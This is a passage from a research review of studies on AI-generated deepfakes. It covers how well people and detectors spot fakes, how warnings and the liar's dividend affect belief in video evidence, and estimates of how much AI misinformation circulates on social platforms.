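| Cooke and colleagues | Images, audio and video, 2024 or earlier | 38.8% | 35.4% | 0.1 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Still faces from StyleGAN2 | 31% | 33% | about 0 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Mostly face-swap videos, 2020 | 50% | 25% | 0.7 |
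| Sarfraz and colleagues | Scenery, history and film, 2025 | 57% | 36% | 0.5 |
| Shykula and colleagues | People talking, 2025–26 | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.8 |
| Liang and colleagues | Crisis footage, 2026 | 60.3% | 22.8% | 1.0 |

People did worst on the older material in the coin-toss study and on still faces from a generator that is now several years old, not in the newest tests, so detection scores haven't simply fallen as generators improved. The studies differ so much in their clips, viewers and instructions that comparing them can't isolate the effect of better technology.

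The best evidence for a decline in people's ability to spot fakes is still the comparison within DF26, where the same people saw old and new fakes. They were worse at spotting the new ones in silent clips of people talking. The Florida result suggests a different conclusion for still faces, because if people were already guessing with StyleGAN2, better generators can't make them any worse at spotting fakes, though these generators can still increase the number and variety of convincing pictures.

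People also find it hard to judge ordinary-looking video, even when they are looking for fakes. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, with an average d-prime of 0.66 (0 means no ability to tell real from fake).

### When most clips are genuine

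In nearly all these tests, about half the clips were fake. In a feed where a smaller share is fake, a viewer's suspicions are much less likely to be correct, even if the viewer is equally good at spotting fakes.

Suppose that 5% of the clips in a feed are AI-generated and that someone judges them as well as the DF26 volunteers did. Out of 1,000 clips:

- 50 are fake, and the viewer calls about 26 of them fake.
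- 950 are genuine, and the viewer calls 228 of them fake.

Only 26 of the 254 clips the viewer called fake are fake, or about 10%. That is twice the 5% chance for a clip picked at random, but far too low to justify accusing somebody of forgery.

Most suspicions that a clip is fake would be wrong, mainly because genuine clips far outnumber fakes rather than because generators have improved. Even with the hit and false alarm rates from CelebDF++, only about 14% of suspicions would be correct.

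People would probably be less suspicious in a real feed than in a test where they expect fakes. If the same viewer became cautious enough to call only 5% of genuine clips fake, the hit rate at a d-prime of 0.77 would fall to about 19%. The viewer would catch roughly 10 of the 50 fakes and wrongly flag about 48 genuine clips, so 17% of the flagged clips would be fake. The extra caution would prevent many false alarms, but the viewer would miss four-fifths of the fakes. Warning people about fakes would have the opposite effect, leading them to catch more fakes but wrongly flag more genuine clips.

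Liang and colleagues set seven conventional software detectors to flag 5% of genuine clips. At that setting, the detectors caught, on average, between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the generator, while random flagging would catch 5%.

### What a silent clip in a test leaves out

Most of these tests removed the sound, which can reveal a fake. Cooke and colleagues showed the same 30 videos with and without sound, and accuracy rose from 50.7% to 55.9% when people could hear it.

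*VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more optimistic result, using close-up videos of tapping, cutting and whispering that people watch for their soothing effect. Ten viewers were right about whether a clip was AI-generated 87.5% of the time, compared with about 71% for the best AI model. But the group was small and included researchers who work on video generation. The viewers could also hear the sound whenever a clip had it, and the study did not measure how much this helped them.

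Speech is harder to check without a picture. In *Warning*, a 2023 study of fake speech, people misjudged about a quarter of the clips, and hearing examples of fakes beforehand barely helped. Detection software separated fake clips from genuine ones perfectly when trained on similar material, but otherwise did worse than guessing.

The tests also remove the source and context available on a real platform, where a viewer can see who posted a video, read the comments and search for other reports of the event. Cooke and colleagues left these out to measure what people can tell from the media alone. If Simon and Altay are right that people judge a video mainly by its source, failing to spot a fake by eye may do little harm when the source is unknown and the viewer is careful. But a false caption or stolen logo could make a mediocre fake more convincing.

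The DF26 volunteers knew they had to separate real clips from fake ones, and they could watch each clip ten times. Someone scrolling through a feed may watch for two seconds while thinking about something else. Prompted viewers are therefore probably more accurate than most people are when nobody has told them to look for fakes.

Viewers in these tests also had little reason to want a clip of, say, a stranger in a studio to be genuine, whereas a voter may badly want a video of a hated politician to be real. Xue and colleagues asked people how likely they would be to share each clip. Overconfident people were more willing to share and more inclined to think that clips were human-made. The study can't show that overconfidence caused the willingness to share, and its clips showed things like cooking and melting glaciers, not anything that people would be eager to believe about an opponent.

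## Experiments on what fakes do to belief and trust

People can mistake a fake for a genuine clip without forming a false belief. For example, a viewer fooled by an AI-generated video of a melting glacier may learn nothing untrue about glaciers. Viewers can also think less of the person in a clip even when they recognise it as fake. Researchers have therefore measured what people believe after watching a fake, whether liars benefit from the existence of fakes, and whether fakes make people doubt genuine material.

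These experiments often report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If seeing a fake raises ratings by 0.2 standard deviations, the average viewer gives a higher rating than about 58% of the people who didn't see it. For an effect of one standard deviation, the figure is about 84%.

### A confession that viewers knew was fake

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments on whether a deepfake still influences people who know that it is one. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

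For the first two, they staged hidden-camera footage of an actor playing John Carter, an invented local official who admits in a bar that he took a bribe. They then put another actor's face over his to make a deepfake. A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

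The first experiment had 175 American participants. Before watching the deepfake, viewers read a warning that it was fake. Someone who accepts that warning has no evidence against Carter and should answer close to 0. The 75 warned viewers averaged 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group, a difference of 0.96 standard deviations. Afterwards, 52 of the warned viewers agreed that the video was a deepfake, but they also averaged 0.87, and 28 of those 52 said that Carter was guilty because of what they had seen in the video.

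The second experiment, with 275 Americans, compared two kinds of warning and also tested both on the genuine video. The table gives the average guilt ratings.

| Video | No warning | Warning that deepfakes exist | Warning that this video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Genuine | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

The control group averaged −0.29. The deepfake therefore raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific warning, which removed a little over 60% of the effect. The remaining effect was 0.60 standard deviations, but only 34 people were in the specific-warning group, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 0.14 and 1.05.

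For their third experiment, with 223 people in the UK, Clark and Lewandowsky used generative AI to make a video of an invented vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat. Among viewers who got no warning, 88% believed the confession because of the video, compared with 56% of those who were warned. Thirty of the warned viewers accepted that the video was fake, but half of them still relied on it.

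These answers may be more reasonable than they first seem. John Carter exists only in the video, and anyone who has watched a crime film is used to calling a character guilty while knowing the scene was staged. Clark and Lewandowsky call this problem "nested fiction" and admit they can't rule it out, although nobody's written explanation showed any confusion about it. The viewers counted as knowing the video was fake also seem to have included people who answered only "maybe yes" when asked. Someone who thinks a confession is probably fake but might be real has some reason to lean towards guilt.

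*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares both authors, reports two experiments with 1,250 people each that gave participants more evidence than one clip. Participants read a 400-word file on an invented hit-and-run, and most then watched an AI-generated podcast guest accuse a local politician of being the driver. Viewers who had read a warning that the video was probably a deepfake were less convinced of his guilt than unwarned viewers, but more convinced than people who had read only the file. The case was again fictional, but the samples were large enough to leave little doubt that a warning reduces the video's effect without eliminating it.

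The second of these experiments also varied the witness's reputation. A voiceover introduced her either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Her reputation accounted for about 10% of the variation in viewers' guilt ratings, compared with 6% for the warning. This gives some support to Simon and Altay's claim that people judge a video largely by its source, although the experiment changed the reputation of the person on screen, not that of whoever posted the clip. Discrediting the witness and warning viewers together removed only about half of the deepfake's effect.

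### Remembering a label and acting on it

People can read labels and remember them well. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* describes an experiment in which viewers watched labelled videos of Joe Biden, some genuine and some fake, and later had to recall which statements came from which. They were right about 93.8% of the fake statements and 84.2% of the genuine ones. These results are compatible with Clark and Lewandowsky's because the two experiments measured different things. The Biden experiment tested whether viewers remembered which statements were fake, but not whether the fake statements had changed their opinion of him. Viewers also made more mistakes about the genuine videos, so some of the suspicion spread to those too.

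Labels on written arguments seem to do even less. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* reports an experiment in which 92% of readers believed a label saying who or what had written a political message, but the messages labelled as AI-written persuaded people just as well. This is less troubling than the John Carter result, because an argument for a policy can be sound whoever wrote it, while a fake confession is worthless as evidence.

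Clark and Lewandowsky also cite a study in which AI labels made people believe online posts less but hardly changed how likely they were to engage with them. Someone may therefore doubt a labelled fake and share it anyway.

### Damage to a real politician

Viewers did not know Carter or the podcast witness. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues, reports an experiment with politicians whom participants already had opinions about. The researchers questioned more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults three times over about a week in 2021, according to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026). Some participants watched a genuine political speech, and others watched a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising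 with the people who had stormed the Capitol, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, ranting against immigrants.

Viewers found both deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches because they were so out of character, but their opinion of the politician still fell. It fell most among the politician's own supporters, since people who already disliked Pelosi or Buma could hardly rate them any lower. The deepfakes did not change viewers' politics, and Americans who heard the fake Pelosi praise the rioters did not view the riot more favorably.

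Some participants read a fact-check straight after the video. It made them believe the video even less but did not repair Pelosi's reputation, so lingering doubt about whether she said the words can't easily explain the damage. Perhaps hearing a familiar voice say something repellent leaves a bad impression that corrections don't remove. Another group read general advice on spotting false news before watching, but it had almost no effect.

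Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, which suggests that a single fake in March will not make a candidate lose in November. But participants saw the fake only once or twice and then heard no more about it. A second viewing increased the damage among Americans, and a fake might appear many times in a real campaign.

### Whether a better-made fake does more

These experiments used fakes of very different quality, so they give some evidence on whether the harm grows as generators improve. In the most direct test, in Ireland, Gillian Murphy and colleagues asked an undergraduate with no special training to make the most convincing deepfakes he could of two politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 443 people then received the same invented stories as text, audio or video, mixed with true stories about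 other events.

Afterwards, 6% of those who had only read a false story said they remembered the event, compared with 14% of those who had heard or seen a home-made deepfake and 25% of those given a more polished one that the student made with a paid service. On this measure, higher quality clearly made the deepfake more effective. But the researchers split 443 people among several versions, and if 100 people saw the polished one, its 25% would have a margin of error of about eight points either way.

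The effect on votes followed a different pattern. The polished deepfake of Harris cut people's desire to vote for him by 23%, but an audio-only version cut it by 31%. The fakes of McDonald had no effect on voting intentions. The content of a story and what people already think of the person in it may matter more than how well the fake is made.

In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of quality by adding flaws. They replaced the presenter's face, his narration or both in an educational video about viruses with imperfect AI-generated versions. Viewers found these versions somewhat less credible than the original but learned just as much from them. Removing the flaws should restore the lost credibility but do little more, because a perfect fake can only look as real as a recording.

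Some fakes have already reached that limit. In the John Carter experiment, unwarned viewers gave the deepfake an average guilt rating of 2.14 and the genuine video 2.18. The data are from April 2023, and the fake was a face-swap made with the free program DeepFaceLab. A generator from 2026 could not have done noticeably better with those viewers, though the forger would not have needed to hire two actors and a bar.

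Comparisons with older kinds of deception are also less alarming than the false-memory figures. *Deepfakes Fool Voters* summarises a study in which Barari, Lucas and Munger showed 5,750 Americans fabricated videos of public officials, or the same kind of misinformation as text or audio. In one experiment, a false story about Elizabeth Warren deceived 42% of people as video or text and 44% as audio, according to *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?* People who saw the video liked Warren slightly less than those given the other formats, but it provoked them no more than an ordinary attack ad. Barari and colleagues were circulating these results by 2021, so their fakes were cruder than today's.

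In a newer experiment, reported in *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) showed 982 Americans false claims about a missing airliner or the war in Ukraine. The claims appeared as text alone, with AI-generated still images, or with genuine video taken out of context. Adding visuals did not reliably make the claims more credible or engaging than text alone, except that people found the miscaptioned video about Ukraine more credible and more engaging. The older technique of miscaptioning real footage therefore worked at least as well as AI-generated images in this experiment, but nobody has yet run the same comparison with a clip from a current video generator.

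Quality therefore matters most when obvious flaws would otherwise give a fake away. Beyond that, further polish seems to make viewers only slightly more likely to believe it, and a written lie is often nearly as convincing. So the argument that better generators will do much more damage has to rest mainly on how many fakes people make and how many viewers see them.

### Watching because an experiment requires it

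Experiments can't measure how many people a fake reaches, because everyone in them has to watch. Clark and Lewandowsky also excluded people who could not say where Carter had hidden the money, a detail from the last seconds of the video, so their results describe only viewers who were still paying attention at the end.

A fake can strongly affect the people who see it but barely change overall public opinion if few people see it. Suppose a fake lowers a candidate's rating by half a point on a seven-point scale among viewers, and 2% of voters see it. The average rating among all voters falls by 0.01 points. Reach matters much less for a fake aimed at one viewer, such as the victim's employer.

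Forced attention also makes warnings more effective. Spearing and colleagues showed theirs alone on the screen for at least five seconds, and they note that real labels are often subtle enough to miss. A feed may therefore weaken the effect of the warning as well as that of the fake.

Most of the experiments also stop too early to show lasting harm. Clark and Lewandowsky asked about guilt within minutes. Murphy and colleagues followed up with some participants a week later, when 86% to 92% could identify the false story from the first session. That is encouraging, but the researchers had already asked them which stories were fake, a question few people who see a fake online will ever have to consider.

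### The liar's dividend for text and for video

The liar's dividend is the benefit a politician hopes to gain by calling a genuine scandal fake. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured this benefit in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. They used real scandals in which four former politicians, two from each party, made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. Some participants read a transcript, and others watched a video of about ten seconds.

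In the main comparison, some participants then read a statement, invented by the researchers, in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation or the video as a deepfake. The rest saw no response. In one version of the statement, the politician suggested that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in another, the politician blamed opponents for a smear.

When politicians responded to a written report, pleading uncertainty raised support for them by an average of 0.17 standard deviations across four experiments, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to about 33%. Support rose among the politician's own party, independents and even voters for the other side.

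The same tactics mostly failed against video. Schiff and colleagues tested each of the two statements in two experiments and found no significant gain in three of the four cases. The exception was blaming opponents in November 2022, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. That experiment took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger than usual. The share of participants who had not heard of deepfakes had also fallen, from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022.

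The dividend was therefore largest for text, which people could fabricate long before AI. One of the experiments also suggests that the politician may not need to mention misinformation. Claiming that the story was fake won more support than apologising, but Schiff and colleagues say only that it did at least as well as a plain denial. If a plain denial works equally well, the gain comes from denying the story, which politicians did before deepfakes existed.

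It is less clear that people believed the denial. In the last experiment, 44% of those who saw no response thought the politician had really made the remark, compared with about 35% of those who read either statement. Earlier experiments, which used a vaguer question, found no clear change. Some people may simply like a politician who fights back. A fact-check can wipe out the gain, which makes the liar's dividend easier to correct than the damage from the Pelosi and Buma deepfakes.

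### Why a German experiment found the dividend for video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel reached a different conclusion in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip in which one of two American state politicians slurred their speech. Participants had to imagine finding the clip on social media with the claim that the speaker was drunk. They then read an invented reply in which the politician either called the clip a deepfake or apologised.

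Politicians who claimed the clip was a deepfake scored about 1.2 points higher for leadership on a seven-point scale, or roughly one standard deviation. This is several times larger than any effect Schiff and colleagues found, even for text. Participants who read this claim were also more likely to think the clip was manipulated.

Schiff and colleagues compared the deepfake claim with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology. An apology confirms the accusation, so it may itself lower a politician's rating. If so, some or most of the 1.2-point difference could come from the apology lowering the rating rather than the lie raising it.

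Another result from the German study supports this reading. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that people's belief that the clip was fake accounted for 0.20 of the 1.2-point difference in leadership ratings, or about a sixth. Something else, such as the admission of fault, must explain the rest. The researchers recommend that future studies add a group that sees no response, which would settle the question.

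Other differences between the experiments probably contributed too:

- Participants found half of the videos that Schiff and colleagues used at least somewhat familiar, and people find it harder to doubt footage they have seen before. The Germans did not know either politician.
- A slur in someone's speech is easier to explain away than a clearly spoken insult. After the apology, people who saw one of the two clips still averaged 4.09 on a scale where 4 meant that they couldn't decide whether it was manipulated.
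- Deepfakes were more familiar in 2024 than in 2021 or 2022, so the excuse may have become more plausible.

The experiments' results are more consistent than their headlines suggest. Falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake can make people somewhat more doubtful about it, and it helps a politician more than admitting to what it shows. When the footage is clear, there is little evidence that the false claim helps more than saying nothing.

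Other people's accusations can also lower confidence in a genuine video. In Marquart's experiment, 788 people completed two surveys three days apart. They found an authentic political video less credible when it was called misinformation or disinformation, and the effect lasted the three days, but their views on the policy it discussed did not change. They found the milder accusation, misinformation, more believable. Clark and Lewandowsky got a similar result when they labelled the genuine John Carter confession a deepfake, which lowered its guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.29. The same label on the genuine video of the vegan influencer had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

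Outside the laboratory, people can look for their own reasons to reject the excuse. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines replies to a Sudanese public figure who tweeted that footage was AI-generated. Most commenters didn't accept this, arguing that AI could not have produced the inside jokes and local slang. That argument might get harder to make as generators improve. People who reply to a tweet are self-selected, so their comments can't show what other readers concluded.

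### Doubt about genuine videos

The most general worry is that people who know about fakes will stop trusting anything. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) tested this at MIT with 100 people in *Seeing Is Not Believing*. In the half of the design that tested simple exposure, one group watched videos clearly disclosed as AI-generated, while a control group watched videos made by humans. Both groups then watched another set of videos, all human-made. Those who had started with AI videos doubted the later ones more, felt less confident in their judgments and reported feeling less socially connected.

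This shows that the doubt can arise without deception, since the researchers had told people which videos were AI-generated. But the sample was small, and the doubt was about videos people watched immediately afterwards. People who have just seen several AI videos in an experiment have good reason to suspect that more will follow.

A one-sentence warning can have a similar effect. When Clark and Lewandowsky reminded people that deepfakes exist, the guilt rating for the genuine John Carter confession fell from 2.18 to 1.49 (0.60 standard deviations). Yet these people were no more likely than unwarned viewers to say that the video was a deepfake. They seem to have trusted it less without deciding that anything was wrong with it. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding such general warnings.

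Doubting a particular video does not necessarily make people trust the news media less. Neither Schiff and colleagues nor Grohmann and colleagues found that a politician's false claim reduced general trust in the media. In the German study, people who thought the clip was manipulated tended to trust the media less, but the correlation was weak (−0.20), and their distrust of the media may have come first.

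### What newspaper readers did after failing a quiz

The best evidence on distrust comes from readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper, because researchers could track what they did as well as what they said. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) invited readers to take a short quiz in February and March 2025 and randomly assigned them to one of two versions. One asked them to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones, and the other asked in which countries some real pictures had been taken. The AI quiz was much harder, with only 28% of answers correct, compared with 88% in the geography quiz.

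Taking the AI quiz raised readers' concern about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations and lowered their trust in the news by 0.1. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) put the loss of trust at only 0.05 standard deviations in a July 2026 presentation covering 17,199 quiz-takers. Trust in the Süddeutsche itself started at 2.91 on a scale that ends at 3 and fell by about 0.02. Researchers could reliably detect an effect this small only because so many people took part.

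The researchers could track about 6,000 of the same readers. Over the next three days, those who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more often than the others. After five months, the share who still subscribed was about 1.1 percentage points higher among the quiz-takers, which amounts to roughly a third fewer cancellations. The true gain in subscribers could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.1 points.

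Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model. AI makes every source less reliable, but it harms a good newspaper least because its journalists can check what they publish. Readers can therefore need the newspaper more even though they trust it slightly less. This is close to what Simon and Altay predicted, and it counts against the idea that awareness of fakes must lead people to give up on the news.

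It is uncertain how far the result extends beyond this newspaper. One of the researchers works there, and 94% of the quiz-takers already subscribed. The extra visits came from heavy readers, while people who seldom visited the site before the quiz visited no more often after it. The experiment can't show what people would do if they get all their news from a video feed and have no trusted newspaper to go back to. It also tested a reminder that AI images are hard to spot, which is much milder than years of encountering them.

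The change in attitude may not have lasted either. The increase in visits shrank over the following weeks and was no longer distinguishable from zero after the first five days. Campante and colleagues surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people in February 2026 and found no effect of the AI quiz on concern or trust. That survey was large enough to detect a lasting 0.3 standard deviation rise in concern, but too small to rule out a 0.05 standard deviation loss of trust.

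## Counts of AI-generated falsehoods in circulation

Nobody has a full count of the AI-generated falsehoods that people see, because platforms share little data and many fakes go unnoticed. Researchers instead sample popular posts or count the falsehoods that users and fact-checkers have found.

### A sample of popular posts

The best estimate comes from Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), the second report of the SIMODS project. Science Feedback, a non-profit that checks scientific claims, worked with several European fact-checking groups. In October 2025 they collected about 3.3 million posts from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, mostly by searching for about 100 terms in each language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics.

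They then drew a random sample of 500 posts per platform in each country, weighted by views, so a video with a million views was 100 times more likely to be chosen than one with 10,000. Professional fact-checkers judged whether each post was misleading and, if so, whether it contained AI-generated images or video.

Because of the weighting, the percentage of sampled posts that are misleading estimates the share of people's viewing that goes to misleading posts. The AI figure is the percentage of those misleading posts that are AI-generated, so multiplying the two gives a fair estimate of the share of viewing that goes to AI-generated misinformation.

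| Platform | Misleading posts | Share of these with AI images or video | AI-generated misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 24% | 6.0% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 19% | 2.3% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 7% | 1.0% |
| X | 10.6% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |

On TikTok, about one in 17 views of posts on these topics went to AI-generated misinformation, compared with about one in 200 on X.

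These figures don't describe a whole feed, since the sample leaves out sport, recipes and celebrity gossip. They may be too high even for posts about public affairs, because half of the search terms, such as "vaccine side effects" and "climate scam", often turn up in misleading posts. The other half were neutral, such as "Zelensky". The percentages also leave out abusive posts and borderline ones (those that support a misleading story without stating a falsehood). Including both in the total number of posts would lower TikTok's 6% to about 4.5%.

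The results are also less precise than they look. Science Feedback puts TikTok's overall rate of misinformation between 22.6% and 27.5%, but that range doesn't account for the choice of search terms. Using the project's earlier data, Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) showed in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* that this choice can add more uncertainty than the sampling does. Rates also differ widely between countries, with about 39% of the TikTok posts misleading in France and 17% in Spain.

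The count could be too high or too low because the fact-checkers identified AI-generated images and video by eye. They check posts for a living, unlike the DF26 volunteers, who missed nearly half the fakes, but they probably still missed some and may have mistaken some genuine footage for AI. They did not try to identify AI-written text.

Only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation carried a visible label, and most of the labelled posts were probably on TikTok. Science Feedback gives figures of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube. It describes these as the share labelled on each platform, but the overall rate could not be 16.5% if no platform labelled more than 14%. The three figures add up to 16.7%, so they are probably shares of all the AI-generated misinformation.

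### Did AI video add to the total?

Sceptics such as Simon and Altay expect AI fakes to mostly replace older kinds of misinformation rather than add to the total. Science Feedback measured the total in spring and October 2025, which is the closest thing to a test of this prediction.

Between the two measurements, the share of misleading posts rose from about 20% to 25% on TikTok and from about 8.5% to 12% on YouTube, but did not change significantly on the other four platforms. The increases occurred on the two platforms with by far the most AI-generated misinformation, as one would expect if AI videos were adding to older falsehoods.

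The researchers changed how they collected posts only on these two platforms. They used search tools in the spring, but TikTok and YouTube gave them access to research interfaces for the October measurement. Some of the rise may therefore come from finding different posts.

AI alone also doesn't easily explain the size of the rise. On YouTube, the total grew by nearly four percentage points, but AI-generated misinformation made up only 2.3% of the October sample, so something else must have contributed even if there was no AI-generated misinformation in the spring. On TikTok, AI could account for the whole five-point rise only if nearly all of October's AI-generated misinformation was new. Nobody can check this, because Science Feedback did not measure the AI share in the spring.

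The two measurements are therefore weak evidence that AI video adds to the total. They are also more than a year old and do not cover the cheaper, longer clips that appeared in late 2026.

### What users of X flag

Community Notes lets users of X write corrections to misleading posts. A note appears to everyone only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, used these notes to build CONVEX, a dataset for comparing AI-generated media with older kinds of visual deception.

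CONVEX contains about 152,000 pairs of a post and a note, written between 2021 and January 2026, in which the note mentions an image or video and calls the post misleading. Some posts appear more than once because they have several notes, and many of the notes never got enough agreement to appear publicly. The researchers sorted the pairs using keywords and an AI model. When they checked 600 by hand, they agreed with 87% to 95% of the labels, depending on the category.

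Over the whole period, miscaptioned media made up 60% of the image entries and 76% of the video entries. AI-generated media made up 16% and 13%, and edited media made up most of the rest.

AI-generated media are catching up, though. The dataset contains 1,524 AI-generated images from 2023, 3,822 from 2024 and 5,520 from 2025. The growth of Community Notes over these years can't easily explain the trend, because the number of edited items stayed fairly stable. Jumps often followed the release of new generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. The timing suggests that better and more accessible tools led to more fakes, although launch publicity may also have made users quicker to suspect AI.

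AI-generated posts were also more likely to go viral, which Chrysidis and colleagues define as ranking in the top 1% for that month by likes, reposts and replies. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among viral posts as in the full dataset, and AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common. In a month when 16% of the flagged images were AI-generated, about 25% of the viral ones would be. Miscaptioned images were slightly less common among viral posts than in the full dataset, at 0.91 times.

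Part of this advantage may come from how posts enter the dataset. Flagged AI-generated videos typically got their first note after 11.3 hours, compared with 9.1 hours for miscaptioned ones, and they got fewer notes. If users overlook many AI-generated posts with small audiences, the ones they do flag will look unusually popular. The measure also doesn't adjust for how many followers each account had.

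Follower counts may well affect how far a post spreads. An earlier study of 91,452 posts with notes that users had rated helpful, *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025), also found that AI-generated misinformation was more likely to go viral. The accounts that posted it had an average of 951,000 followers, compared with 586,000 for other misleading posts, but the paper's abstract describes these accounts as smaller. The typical account may have been small, since a few very large accounts can raise an average.

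The posts' popularity does not show that people believed them, since someone who likes a funny fake of a celebrity may know that it is fake. In CONVEX, AI-generated posts drew a larger share of their engagement from likes, while miscaptioned posts drew more replies and reposts. Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that 30% of AI-generated posts were about entertainment, compared with 17% of the others. A language model rated the AI-generated posts slightly less believable and less harmful.

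Drolsbach and Pröllochs classed only 5% of the posts in their sample, from January 2023 to January 2025, as AI-generated. This figure is less certain than the sample size suggests. A language model classified the posts, and three research assistants checked 400 of them. On average, the assistants judged 75% of the posts that the model had classed as AI-generated to be so, but also 22% of the rest. If their answers were right, the true share would be near 25%, but they often disagreed with one another, so the 5% can't be reliably corrected this way. It also can't serve as a baseline for the higher shares in CONVEX, because the earlier study included posts without pictures and counted only those with helpful notes.

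### Agreement about fakes, and the fakes nobody flags

Users of X agree more readily about flagged videos that are AI-generated than about those that are miscaptioned or edited. Chrysidis and colleagues found that notes reached a verdict on 36% of the flagged AI-generated videos, compared with about 30% of the others. Helpful ratings were also more common (81% against 71%). There was hardly any difference for images.

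The advantage for video may not last. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that AI-generated media still contain flaws that people of different political views can all see. Better generators remove those flaws. But correcting a miscaptioned clip requires finding out where it came from, and that task doesn't change when generators improve.

Chrysidis and colleagues tested six detection systems on about 21,700 images from X, half of them AI-generated and half genuine but miscaptioned. All six caught a smaller share of the newer AI-generated images. RINE, a specialised detector, caught 75% of those from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. Google's Gemma 3, a general-purpose model, fell from 82% to 62%. False alarm rates stayed roughly level.

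This affects the counts as well as the detectors, because people who write notes often cite AI tools as evidence, and many link to replies from Grok, the chatbot built into X. In the test, a version of Grok caught 52% of the AI-generated images and wrongly flagged 21% of the genuine ones. If people and software miss a growing share of fakes, counts based on flags will understate the growth in fakes. The same could happen to any later measurement that relies on spotting AI by eye.

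### What fact-checkers choose to check

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded body, asks fact-checking organisations every month what they have published. In December 2025, 252 of 1,605 articles were about AI-generated or AI-altered content (16%, a record at the time) (EDMO, *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise*, 2026). The share rose to 20% in January, or 325 of 1,633 articles (EDMO, *Crises in the USA, Venezuela, Greenland and Iran fuel disinformation in Europe*, 2026). It fell to 17% in February, or 211 of 1,253 (EDMO, *Disinformation uses the Olympics to spread anti-Ukrainian false news*, 2026).

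Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking agency, compiled a longer series by searching Google's index of fact-checks in at least ten languages. Ferreira (2026) reports in *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns* that Lupa found 160 checks of AI-generated falsehoods in 2023, 578 in 2025 and another 205 by March 2026. The article's other totals imply about 270 in 2024. The number therefore roughly doubled in the year after the many elections of 2024, which suggests that elections were not the main cause of the growth.

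Both series count articles rather than falsehoods, so a fake debunked by ten organisations counts ten times. Neither is weighted by how many people saw each fake. The news also affects what fact-checkers work on. In March 2026, 39% of the network's 1,690 articles concerned the war between Israel, the United States and Iran, according to EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026). A war that prompts dramatic fake footage can raise the AI share for a month without any change in the technology.

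The organisations that respond also change from month to month. The network's coordinator, Tommaso Canetta, told the EESC, an EU advisory body, that the network has 55 members. Only 38 of them contributed in December, 34 in January and 32 in February. A drop of three percentage points between two months is therefore hard to interpret.

Most importantly, these shares can't show whether AI adds to the total number of falsehoods, because fact-checkers have limited time. The network published almost the same number of articles in December and January, although the number about AI rose by 73. An organisation that checks more AI fakes has to leave something else unchecked, so the AI share would rise even if older falsehoods were spreading as much as ever.

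### How many of the fakes matter

Many AI-generated falsehoods are too trivial or implausible to do much damage. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, assessed 112 items that the British charity Full Fact had checked between January 2025 and March 2026. They judged that 46 of them (41%) had substantive potential to contribute to a specific harm, such as violent unrest, money lost to scams or damage to health.

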